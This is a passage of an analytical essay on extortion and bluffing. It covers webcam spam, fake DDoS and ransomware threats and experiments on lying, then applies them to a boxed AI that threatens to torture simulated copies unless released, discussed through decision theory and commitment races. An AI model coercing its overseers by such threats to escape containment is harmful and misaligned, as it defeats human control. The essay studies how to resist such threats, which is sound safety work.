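They could not work out what share of recipients paid, because the emails in their sample never arrived. Their estimate of the spammers' costs allows a rough guess. They assume that the spammers rented a network of hijacked computers for $10,000 a month, which is enough to send 100 million emails. If the spammers used all of that capacity for 11 months, they sent 1.1 billion emails and received one payment for about every 470,000. But each email cost them only a hundredth of a cent, so one payment in about 5.8 million would have covered the rental. That second figure is the chance of compliance, *k*/*G*, at which bluffers break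 even. On these assumptions people paid about 12 times as often as that, and another bluffer could still have made money. (The estimate leaves out the work of writing the emails and turning Bitcoin into cash.)

A quoted password is the nearest real equivalent to a threatener reciting one of the target's private memories. The spammers demanded more in English ($745 on average) than in Spanish ($249), but no more from people whose password or phone number they had. We don't know whether quoting the password persuaded more people to pay, because the spammers used the same payment addresses in different versions of the email.

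Newer counts each cover a different set of addresses, so they do not form a trend. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) traced 2,599 payments between January 2019 and July 2023, typically under 1,000 euros. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and classed 20,435 of them as extortion. A typical subject line was "YOU PERVERT, I RECORDED YOU!" Across the whole collection, 10,352 emails asked only for a cryptocurrency payment, and nearly all of these were extortion. These 10,352 emails contained 2,539 traceable addresses, of which 215 had ever received anything. Those 215 had received 816 payments worth $414,979, some dating from 2018. The most widely used address appeared in 465 different emails and had collected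 $1,801.

These totals are probably too low. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) points out that if spammers create a new address for every recipient, the addresses in intercepted emails will never show a payment, because those emails have no victims. Some spammers now come close to doing this. Park and colleagues found 917 Litecoin addresses of one type that appeared only 1,070 times in total. Using a separate address for each recipient would also let a spammer see who had paid, as a real blackmailer would need to. But creating addresses is practically free, so a bluffer can do it too.

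### Threats under a borrowed name

In March 2016, a gang calling itself the Armada Collective began emailing online businesses and threatening them with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. Prince (2016), in *Empty DDoS Threats*, reported that more than 100 existing and potential customers of his internet security company, Cloudflare, had received the threat. The gang demanded between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000.

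Cloudflare could not find a single attack, and neither could the other security firms it asked. Nearly all the targets Prince knew of had refused to pay, so the gang had many chances to carry out its threat. It also asked several victims to send the same amount to the same address, so it could not have known which of them had paid and which to attack. Even so, an analyst at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that victims had sent the gang more than $100,000. At the prices it was asking, $100,000 would have come from between 4 and 22 businesses.

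If each threat independently had a 3% chance of leading to an attack, the chance of seeing no attacks after 100 threats would be about 5%. But these threats came from one gang and weren't independent, so they are much stronger evidence about that gang than about extortionists in general. Prince warned that several other groups did attack businesses that refused to pay. In *DDoS Extortion*, Bambenek (2016) called such threats "almost universally an empty threat", but noted that extortionists occasionally paid for a small attack and used it to threaten a larger one.

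The gang took its name from an earlier Armada Collective that had carried out attacks. That group went quiet in November 2015, and two months later police arrested alleged members of a gang linked to it. The imitators' emails told recipients to look the name up on Google, so they could use the first group's reputation without attacking anyone. Even the first group had exaggerated. It claimed it could send 500 gigabits of traffic a second, but Cloudflare and other firms never saw an attack above 60. The imitators claimed they could send more than 1,000.

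The FBI's *Mail Scam Targeting Corporate Executives Claims Ties to Ransomware* (2025) describes letters mailed to American executives in the name of the "BianLian Group", a well-known gang that steals and publishes companies' data. The senders claimed to have taken thousands of sensitive files and demanded between $250,000 and $500,000 within ten days, through a QR code linked to a Bitcoin wallet. The FBI judged the letters to be a scam and had found no connection with the real gang. Rapid7's *Fake BianLian Ransomware Letters in Circulation* (2025) adds that there was no evidence that BianLian had broken into any recipient's network.

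Neither the FBI nor Rapid7 gives the number of letters or payments, so nobody can calculate how often the scam worked. It could have made money even if it rarely did. If each letter cost a dollar to print and post, one payment of $250,000 would have covered 250,000 letters. A company can search its own network for signs of a break-in, so this threat is easier to check than one about simulations.

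### Proof of theft and promises to delete

A ransomware gang breaks into a company's network, copies files and often encrypts the originals. It can usually prove the theft by releasing a sample of the files. Since real thieves can do this easily, a gang that claims a theft but releases no sample invites suspicion, as in the unravelling argument.

The gang may then offer to sell a key that unlocks the encrypted files, a promise to delete the stolen copies, or both. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) notes that a victim can test a key immediately, but one who pays for deletion may receive only a chat message.

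Police have had one good chance to check whether a gang kept that promise. In February 2024, the British National Crime Agency, the FBI and partners from nine other countries took over the systems of LockBit, then the most harmful ransomware gang in the world. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* reported that some of the data on those systems belonged to victims who had paid. Trend Micro, a security company that helped to analyse LockBit's software, said this contradicted what the gang had told victims in negotiations. The agency did not say how many victims were involved, so we don't know how often LockBit broke its promises.

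Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many lawyers and incident specialists recommended paying LockBit because the gang had a strong financial incentive to honour its deals. The advice looked reasonable in the short term because they thought the gang was fairly unlikely to publish a payer's data.

Future victims could see whether LockBit published the files of a victim who paid, but not whether it kept them. Concern for its reputation therefore gave the gang a reason not to publish the files, but no reason to delete them. Similarly, someone threatened with simulated copies can't see whether the threatener runs them.

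A gang that means to keep its promise to delete stolen data may still be unable to. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole customer data from the business software company Klue. Coveware by Veeam says that somebody purportedly paid a ransom to have the data deleted. A second criminal group then turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names, and threatened the victims again. Coveware cites reports that Icarus had been hacked, but cautions that the full story is uncertain.

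Estimates of how many victims pay depend on which victims are counted. Coveware by Veeam uses its own cases, which it says are not a representative sample. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* gives an earlier Coveware figure for victims who lost data without any encryption. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports an estimate by Chainalysis. *The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries by the security company Sophos, bases its payment figure only on organizations whose data the attackers encrypted.

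| Source of the figure | Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware by Veeam | All its cases | 2025, by quarter | 27%, 26%, 23%, 20% |
| Coveware by Veeam | All its cases | First half of 2026, by quarter | 23%, 19% |
| Coveware, in Help Net Security | Data theft only | Third quarter of 2025 | 19% |
| Coveware by Veeam | Data theft only | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
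| Chainalysis, in Computing | Ransomware victims | 2025 | 28.8% |
| Sophos | Data encrypted | Survey of early 2026 | 48% |

In Coveware's cases, the overall payment rate was 36% as recently as the second quarter of 2024. Chainalysis reports a much steeper fall, from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, which may explain part of that fall.

Both times, the payment rate among theft-only victims, who could buy only a promise, was four percentage points below the overall rate. This fits the idea that people pay less for what they can't verify, but it is weak evidence, because companies with encrypted files are also under pressure to get back to work and the overall rate already includes the theft-only cases.

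Companies that pay for a promise can pay a great deal. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases rose 176% to $1,880,612, while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware attributes the rise in the average mainly to the Silent Ransom gang, which stole confidential legal records from well-known law firms and threatened to publish them. If publication would ruin a firm, its compliance threshold is low, so it might rationally pay for a promise it mostly disbelieves.

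A small demand also lowers the threshold for paying. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang generally made lower demands of medium-sized companies and had an above-average payment rate. But SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's view that paying to stop stolen data from spreading has "de minimis to zero utility".

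### How often people lie when it pays

Criminals are probably more willing to lie than most people. Experiments with ordinary volunteers show roughly how many people would refrain from a profitable lie.

In *Deception* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy paired volunteers who did not know each other. The sender in each pair knew how much options A and B would pay them both. The receiver knew neither amount and chose an option after reading a message from the sender about which one would earn the receiver more. Option A was always better for the receiver and B for the sender, so every sender had a reason to lie. Gneezy ran three versions, with 75 pairs in each:

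- If a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied.
- If it gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10, 17% lied.
- If it gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10, 52% lied.

Most receivers (78%) followed the message's recommendation. They could not know that the sender's interests were opposed to theirs, whereas the target of a threat knows what the threatener wants.

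Some senders may have told the truth out of generosity. To test this, Gneezy let other volunteers choose between the same pairs of payments without sending any message. Across the three pairs, 66%, 42% and 90% took the payment that was better for themselves, all well above the shares who lied. Many people who would take the money directly were therefore unwilling to lie for it.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). In a typical study, participants roll a die or toss a coin in private, report the result and receive money based on that report. The researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can compare all the reports with what chance would produce. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a coin toss paid only for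 heads, that would mean about a quarter of the people who tossed tails claimed heads.

The size of the prize made little difference in the pooled studies, although raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the rate of lying in Gneezy's experiment. The two results may be compatible, because lying about a die roll takes money from the researchers, while lying in Gneezy's game takes it from another volunteer. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, but an anonymous threatener has little reason to care about being seen as honest.

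These rates can stand in for the bluff rate in the earlier example, where 2% of possible threateners had a genuine threat and the target should give in above a credence of 0.1:

| Assumed behaviour of threateners without a genuine threat | Bluff rate | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like Gneezy's senders with $1 to gain and $10 of harm to do | 0.17 | 10.7% |
| Like the average participant in the pooled studies | 0.25 | 7.5% |
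| Like Gneezy's senders with $1 to gain and $1 of harm to do | 0.36 | 5.4% |
| Like Gneezy's senders with $10 to gain and $10 of harm to do | 0.52 | 3.8% |
| Everyone bluffs | 1 | 2% |

Only the most restrained group would make the claim believable enough, and only barely. People prepared to threaten someone with torture are unlikely to be that restrained. Each person who refuses to lie also makes the remaining liars more credible, so a few bluffers could more easily exploit a mostly honest population.

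### Kartik's theory of lying costs

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) explains what happens when lying bothers people more the further they stray from the truth. Take Sally, who wants a job whose demands are 0.1 above her ability. Suppose she loses the square of the gap between the job she gets and the one she wants, plus the square of any exaggeration. Let *θ* be her ability and *m* what she says it is. If Rayco can work out her true ability from her statement, exaggerating slightly more brings the job closer to what she wants but makes the lie larger. The two effects balance when

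(*m* − *θ*) × *m′* = 0.1

where *m′* is how fast the statement rises with ability. The least able person tells the truth. Further up the scale, the exaggeration soon settles at almost exactly 0.1, and Rayco subtracts it. Nearly everyone lies, but up to this point nobody fools Rayco. If lying bothered Sally twice as much, she would exaggerate by 0.05.

This fails near the top of the scale. Someone whose ability is 0.98 can't claim 1.08, so the most able people all claim the maximum and Rayco can't tell them apart.

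The theory accounts for people who lie but not by as much as they could. In the pooled studies, participants also reported good results other than the best one more often than chance would predict. But almost all the senders in Kartik's theory exaggerate, whereas many volunteers appear to be completely honest, so the discomfort of lying must vary from person to person. In Gneezy's experiment, it also depended on how much the lie would hurt somebody else, which the theory leaves out.

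The original Armada Collective's claim of 500 gigabits could be an exaggeration of this kind, since the group did have some ability to attack. Security firms could measure its attacks and discount later claims accordingly, but nobody has a similar measurement for a claim to be running a million copies.

### From extortion victims to possible copies

Extortion victims have paid even when the sender's only evidence was a leaked password or a borrowed name. A threatener that could recite a private memory might therefore get more compliance than the memory justified.

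The Armada imitators and the BianLian letter writers used the names of gangs that had carried out real attacks. Someone who threatens to run simulations would have no such established name to use.

Extortion victims can also learn from refusing. Cloudflare's customers could see that the deadline had passed and their websites still worked, and Prince could tell the next people threatened. An original that refuses a simulation threat gets no comparable evidence to share.

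Most of these criminals also want to extort money again, so they have some reason to protect their reputations, while a boxed AI may need to succeed only once.

The most important difference between ordinary extortion and simulation threats is that extortion victims know they are not copies. An email about webcam footage has one recipient whether it is true or false, so the share of threats that are true equals the share of recipients who get a true one. For simulation threats these shares can differ enormously, because every copy hears the genuine threat too. Even if only one threat in 10,000 were genuine, a target that uses the self-indication assumption would put the odds at about 100 to 1 that the threat it heard was genuine, if genuine threats involved a million copies.

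## How the target's own policy affects the threats it receives

In most of the examples so far, the target faced a fixed pool of 1,000 possible threateners, and only the share who bluffed could change. But a target known for giving in would attract new threateners. People who had never thought of threatening Dave would start once they heard that he opens boxes.

If one threatener is genuine and *m* bluffers make the same claim, the target's credence in any one of the claims is 1/(1 + *m*). That is 0.5 with one bluffer, 0.2 with four, and 0.1 with nine. For a harm of 9 and a cost of 1, the compliance threshold is 0.1, so with more than nine bluffers complying no longer makes sense, at least for a target that counts claims rather than hearers.

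If a bluffer loses 1 by lying and wins 100 when the target obeys, it gains 99 from a target that always obeys, so bluffers keep arriving until there are nine for every genuine threat. The target then loses 9 if it obeys all ten claims, because of the nine bluffs, and 9 if it refuses them all, because of the one genuine threat, so its willingness to obey has gained it nothing.

A target that always refused would also lose 9 to the genuine threatener, but the nine bluffers would have no reason to send threats, so every claim it received would be genuine. A target that decides case by case would believe such a claim and pay, and the bluffers would come back. A fixed policy of refusal therefore means refusing threats that one believes, and the number of bluffers is not enough to justify it.

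### The case for always refusing

Yudkowsky gave a short version of this justification in his reply to Armstrong's post about the boxed AI. He wrote that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. His point was that an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that threatening him will get it reset. He was not counting on switching the AI off before it could torture anyone, since it might already have done so.

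A threatener that can't predict Dave's answer probably can't simulate him either. If it can't, its threat is a bluff, and he loses nothing by defying it.

Decision theorists have studied this kind of reasoning in cases without copies. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who can predict perfectly what it will do because he has its source code. He has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI sends him $100 million within a day. He is very cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

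Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it against an AI that refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone using causal decision theory to choose beforehand which kind of AI to build would choose one that refuses.

They propose that an agent should choose a *policy*, a rule for what to do on each possible observation, before taking account of what it has observed. They remark that such an agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. The target of a simulated-copy threat may literally be in that position, if the threatener runs copies to rehearse the conversation.

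In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares develop the idea into a general theory. It holds that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function that an accurate predictor also computes, and ask which output would lead to the best results. In their example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay.

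Whether this theory recommends refusing depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. An agent that always refuses then loses $900 on average, while one that would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should refuse even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the prediction was wrong. If the error rate were above 0.1%, paying would be the better policy.

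If a target would lose 1 by giving in and 9 by being hurt, refusing is better as long as the threatener wrongly expects compliance less than one time in nine, or about 11%. If the harm is 99 times the loss from giving in, the limit is about 1%. If the target counts a harm of 9 to each of a million copies, the limit is one in nine million. A threatener running exact copies of a software target might be that accurate, but one predicting a human probably would not. So large numbers of copies weaken the case for refusing, even when the policy is meant to prevent the threat.

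### Refusing after deterrence has failed

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that people can have good reason to become the kind of person who ignores threats, but he denied that this makes it rational to ignore a threat once somebody has made it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) replies to David Gauthier, who had argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in one's interests.

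In Parfit's example, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and intends to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then the man with the bomb has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational to refuse now and die for a coconut. In one version, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the threatened man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut.

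In deciding whether to refuse a threat, Yudkowsky and Soares would count the threats that were never made because the victim was going to refuse. If an agent makes an exception once it is actually threatened, accurate predictors will treat it as an agent that gives in. Parfit counts only what the victim can still change, and once a threat has been made, the disposition to refuse has already failed to deter it. Both sides agree that it is better to become someone who refuses threats. They disagree only about whether such a person should still refuse after a threatener has mistakenly threatened them, which should rarely happen.

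Parfit discusses another case in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. This works because the robber watches him take the drug and knows what it does. Dave would find it hard to prove through a text terminal that he had made himself similarly immune to threats. An AI can alter its own code, as in the earlier proposal for a rogue AI that makes itself unable to understand threats. But the threatener still has to know about the change.

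Soares and Fallenstein consider a blackmailer who copied an AI's code before the AI could change itself to refuse blackmail. Causal decision theory tells the AI not to change, because changing now can't affect what the old copy does. If the AI is sure that the old copy would also decline to change, it expects to be blackmailed anyway. It would then even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser, since a refuser loses $150 million instead of $100 million. An AI that expects the old copy to reason exactly as it does should make the change, because the blackmailer, studying the old code, would foresee it and not blackmail the AI. This matters for any AI whose software a threatener has already stolen.

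### Threateners that refusal does not deter

A bluffer that can't simulate the target also can't tell what its policy is, so a policy of refusing doesn't deter it. The spammers who claimed to have webcam footage wrote to millions of people without knowing who would pay, and people who had resolved not to pay got the emails too. These bluffs are mostly a nuisance, since a target loses nothing by refusing them.

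A refuser also has more reason to think a threat is a bluff. Suppose 20 genuine threateners want only compliance, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a refuser for someone who would comply. On average, one of them threatens the refuser. If 180 bluffers who can't predict anyone's response also send threats, the refuser's credence in each claim is 1/181, or about 0.6%. A target that complies hears from all 20 genuine threateners and has a credence of 10%. Under the self-indication assumption, though, a refuser told that there were a million copies would still be almost certain that it was one of them, so it would have to rely on the argument about policies.

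If threateners can't tell refusers from payers, whether their threats are profitable depends on how many people pay. In the earlier example, a threatener spends 5 on running the copies and 10 on punishing them after a refusal, for a prize of 100. Genuine threats made to everyone are then profitable if more than about 14% of targets give in, and bluffs that cost 1 each are profitable if more than 1% do. One person's refusal barely changes the share who give in.

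A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a target might follow a more conventional decision theory one time in 10,000, in case strict refusal led to a pointless standoff. If a bluff costs 1 and wins 100 when it succeeds, that rate would attract no bluffers. But the webcam spammers needed only about one payment per 5.8 million emails to cover their costs, so one in 10,000 would be very profitable for them.

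Another reader objected to Yudkowsky that the AI could instead simulate people who resemble him in most respects but would not press reset. The reader thought this would give Yudkowsky little reason to suspect that he was in the box himself. The simulation could still be terrible for the people in it, so a target that cares about them has something to lose even if its own policy is perfectly clear.

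The threatener might also commit first. A commenter pointed out that a target's commitment to refuse exists only to discourage blackmail, so it fails against someone who has already committed to blackmail everyone regardless. The threatener would carry out its threat, and both sides would lose. The commenter concluded that anyone who expects to blackmail people should immediately and publicly promise to ignore their targets' commitments to refuse.

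*The Commitment Races problem* generalizes this worry. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw out his steering wheel wins. If both do this before noticing that the other has, they crash. The essay describes two hypothetical AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war.

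An agent comes first in this contest if it commits before learning about the other side's commitments, even if it commits later in time. Reputation limits the problem when the stakes are low, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully to return tomorrow. According to the essay, an AI might face stakes too high for reputation to matter, or might not believe that other powerful agents are watching.

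The target of a simulated-copy threat also has to judge whether the threatener has really committed itself to ignoring a refusal. A threatener can say "I will ignore your refusal" as easily as "I am running copies of you", and it still gains nothing by committing itself in secret.

A *surrogate goal* might avoid the contest by redirecting the harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refuses, the advertisements never run. An agent facing a threat to its copies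 might similarly care as much about the threatener wasting the same computing power on a meaningless calculation as about harm to the copies.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios. Describing the goal in the prompt worked much less well than training the model on examples. A method with three separate steps did about as well as training. It detects the surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and has the model answer the translation without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows nobody will really get hurt may be less inclined to give in, and Alice has to trust that her new threat works as well as the old one.

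This means that carrying out a genuine threat causes no suffering, and unlike a commitment to refuse, it doesn't harm Alice. But it does not reduce bluffing. A bluffer can threaten to waste computing power as easily as it can threaten to torture someone, so Bob's agent gives in to as many bluffers as before.

### Threats and offers

Some threateners would hurt the copies even if they knew that the target would refuse. Another commenter under Armstrong's post thought it was obvious that the target should ignore blackmail but respond to offers that leave both sides better off. The commenter didn't know how to derive this rule, and following it requires the target to tell blackmail from such offers.

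A reply suggested that the difference lies in the motive. Suppose an AI creates a billion beings, starts torturing them and offers to stop permanently in return for something. If it did so to extract payment, the target should refuse, because the target's willingness to pay caused the torture. If the AI did so because it enjoys torture, the target's policy did not cause it, and a deal could benefit both of them. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly describe a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in.

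The target can't observe the motive, and a threatener that knows about the rule will say that it was torturing people anyway, since this claim, too, takes no effort to make. If one AI enjoys the harm and more than nine others pretend to, a target with the usual threshold of 0.1 should turn them all down. An AI could also start torturing people before it makes its demand, so that the demand would look like an offer to stop.

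Armstrong's AI says it will torture only the copies that keep the box shut, which is some evidence that it is using torture as leverage. An AI that tortured for pleasure would have no reason to talk to its victims first and spare those who gave the right answer. An offer to stop would be more believable if it concerned victims who had no say in whether the box was opened. The target would still have to trust the AI to stop, as companies that pay thieves to delete stolen data have to trust them to delete it.

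### Whether to look at proof

A perfect proof seems to help a target that decides each case as it comes, because the target can then refuse bluffers and give in only to genuine threateners. If the prior share of genuine threateners is 0.02 and the harm is 9, refusing without looking at the proof has an expected loss of 0.18, so the target should accept a loss of up to about 0.18 to see it.

But in the earlier example, proof also raised the number of genuine threats from 20 to 200. A target that never looks at the proof loses 9 to each of the 20, or 180 in all. One that always looks and obeys loses 1 to each of the 200, or 200 in all, and its reputation may attract more threats. This difficulty underlies the commenter's question, mentioned earlier, about verifying an opponent's commitment.

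Someone replied that the AI may have already committed to carry out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. The commenter agreed that a target who believed this would have a reason to look. But to convince the target that it has made this commitment, the AI needs a second proof, and the target can decline to look at that one too. A threatener that foresees this gains nothing by making either commitment.

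The commenter had first thought that being human might be an advantage here, because most people could not follow such a proof or be sure it had no deliberate flaw. But an AI can also refuse to look at the proof. Another reader resolved to run away screaming from anyone who offered evidence that they could simulate him.

A target needs to avoid seeing a valid proof only if it expects to give in once convinced, much as the man in Parfit's example takes the drug because he would otherwise open the safe. Refusing to look also works only on evidence that the target can avoid. Dave can decline to inspect the AI's machines, but if a line of text describes his childhood memories, he will have read it before he can choose not to.

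*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation can help the agents if distrust is the only thing keeping them from cooperating, but it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent AI could avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. He now claims only that the scheme would keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

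### Refusal compared with deciding on credence

Here is how the two approaches do against different threateners, when giving in loses the original 1 and a copy that refuses suffers a harm of 9:

| Threatener | A target that always refuses | A target that gives in when its credence is above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffer that runs no copies | Loses nothing | Loses 1 each time it gives in |
| Genuine, predicts the target well | Rarely gets threatened | Gets threatened and loses 1 |
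| Genuine, predicts the target badly | Suffers the 9 | Loses 1 |
| Wants the harm anyway | Suffers the 9, unless it accepts an offer to stop | Loses 1, and also suffers the 9 if the threatener breaks its word |

Suppose that 100 bluffers and 20 genuine threateners would approach a target that pays. Of the genuine threateners, 12 predict well, 4 predict badly, and 4 want the harm anyway but would stop if paid. The target's credence in each claim is 20/120, or about 17%, so a target that decides on credence gives in to all 120, and its original loses 1 each time, or 120 in total. A target that always refuses receives no threats from the 12 good predictors and loses 9 to each of the other 8 genuine threateners, or 72 in total.

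A target that decides by its credence that a threat is genuine wrongly assumes it would receive all 20 genuine threats whatever its policy. On that assumption, refusing would lose 20 × 9 = 180, while obeying would lose only 120 (100 on the bluffs and 20 on the genuine threats), so obeying looks better. Refusing is the better policy if at least 7 of the 20 genuine threateners would leave a refuser alone. If only 6 would, the refuser loses 14 × 9 = 126, more than the 120 lost by obeying.

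When nobody can check the claim, there may be fewer than 7, because most threateners that run and hurt copies in that situation have some motive other than compliance. Refusal deters more genuine threateners when they can prove their claims, because far more of them then run copies only to make the target comply.
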